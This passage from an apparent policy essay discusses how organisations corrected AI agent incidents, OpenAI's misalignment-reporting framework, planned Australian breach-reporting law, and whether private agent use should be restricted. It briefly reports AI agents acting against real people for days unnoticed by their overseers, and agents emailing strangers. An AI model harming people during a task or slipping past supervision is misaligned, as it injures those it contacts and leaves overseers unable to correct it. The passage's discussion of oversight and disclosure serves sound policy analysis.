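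Outside complaints often prompted corrections. Sage had counted its agents' 300 emails in November 2025 but tightened the instructions only after Pike's post in December. OpenAI had its first warning in May and rebuilt its procedures after Hugging Face made the attack public. AISI acted on its own alert and Andon on its own losses, so outside pressure isn't always necessary. Nearly all of these changes are known from announcements by the organisations that made the mistakes, and outsiders haven't tested whether the changes work.

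Disclosure has changed too. In September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six reports of unexpected behaviour. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the company aims to publish simple cases within 6 business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those where OpenAI may have to notify a third party, have no fixed timetable. The Medicare breach would presumably have been a complex case. Kwon has separately promised to notify affected parties immediately, which would matter more to them than a published report.

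So far, companies decide for themselves whether to notify anyone. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the Australian government has accepted a recommendation to make reporting compulsory for AI companies and plans to introduce the law in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic have told parliament that they would welcome such a law.

### Replacing private use, or adding to it

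The record so far doesn't support restricting private agents and relying on organised experiments for the useful discoveries that outsiders make. Organisers leave out the scaffolds and careless choices that they would be ashamed of, and private users probably put in far more hours. A Village with ten times as many agents also wouldn't reduce the number of people running their own, since OpenClaw is free to download.

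Moving the work to better-equipped organisations would not guarantee better supervision either. OpenAI and AISI both missed agents that were acting against real people for days. A developer that restricted private agents on safety grounds would have to explain why its own agents needed less restriction.

Experiments can still add a good deal, especially the kind of records that private users don't share. Kapoor and colleagues want developers to give outside evaluators early access to models and legal protection when safety testing would break the terms of service. This would let more people run documented experiments with the strongest models, including people who don't share the developer's idea of what might go wrong. It would also increase the number of agents contacting strangers, unless the protection came with conditions on whom the agents may contact.

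Some of the oversight in the experiments could be extended to private use. When Shambaugh was looking for an explanation, nobody had a duty to give him MJ Rathbun's transcripts. Australia's planned reporting rule is for AI companies, so it probably wouldn't have covered an anonymous person renting several companies' models. A rule covering individuals would first need a way to identify them, such as a contact address attached to each agent's accounts, and many people with harmless agents would object to being identified.
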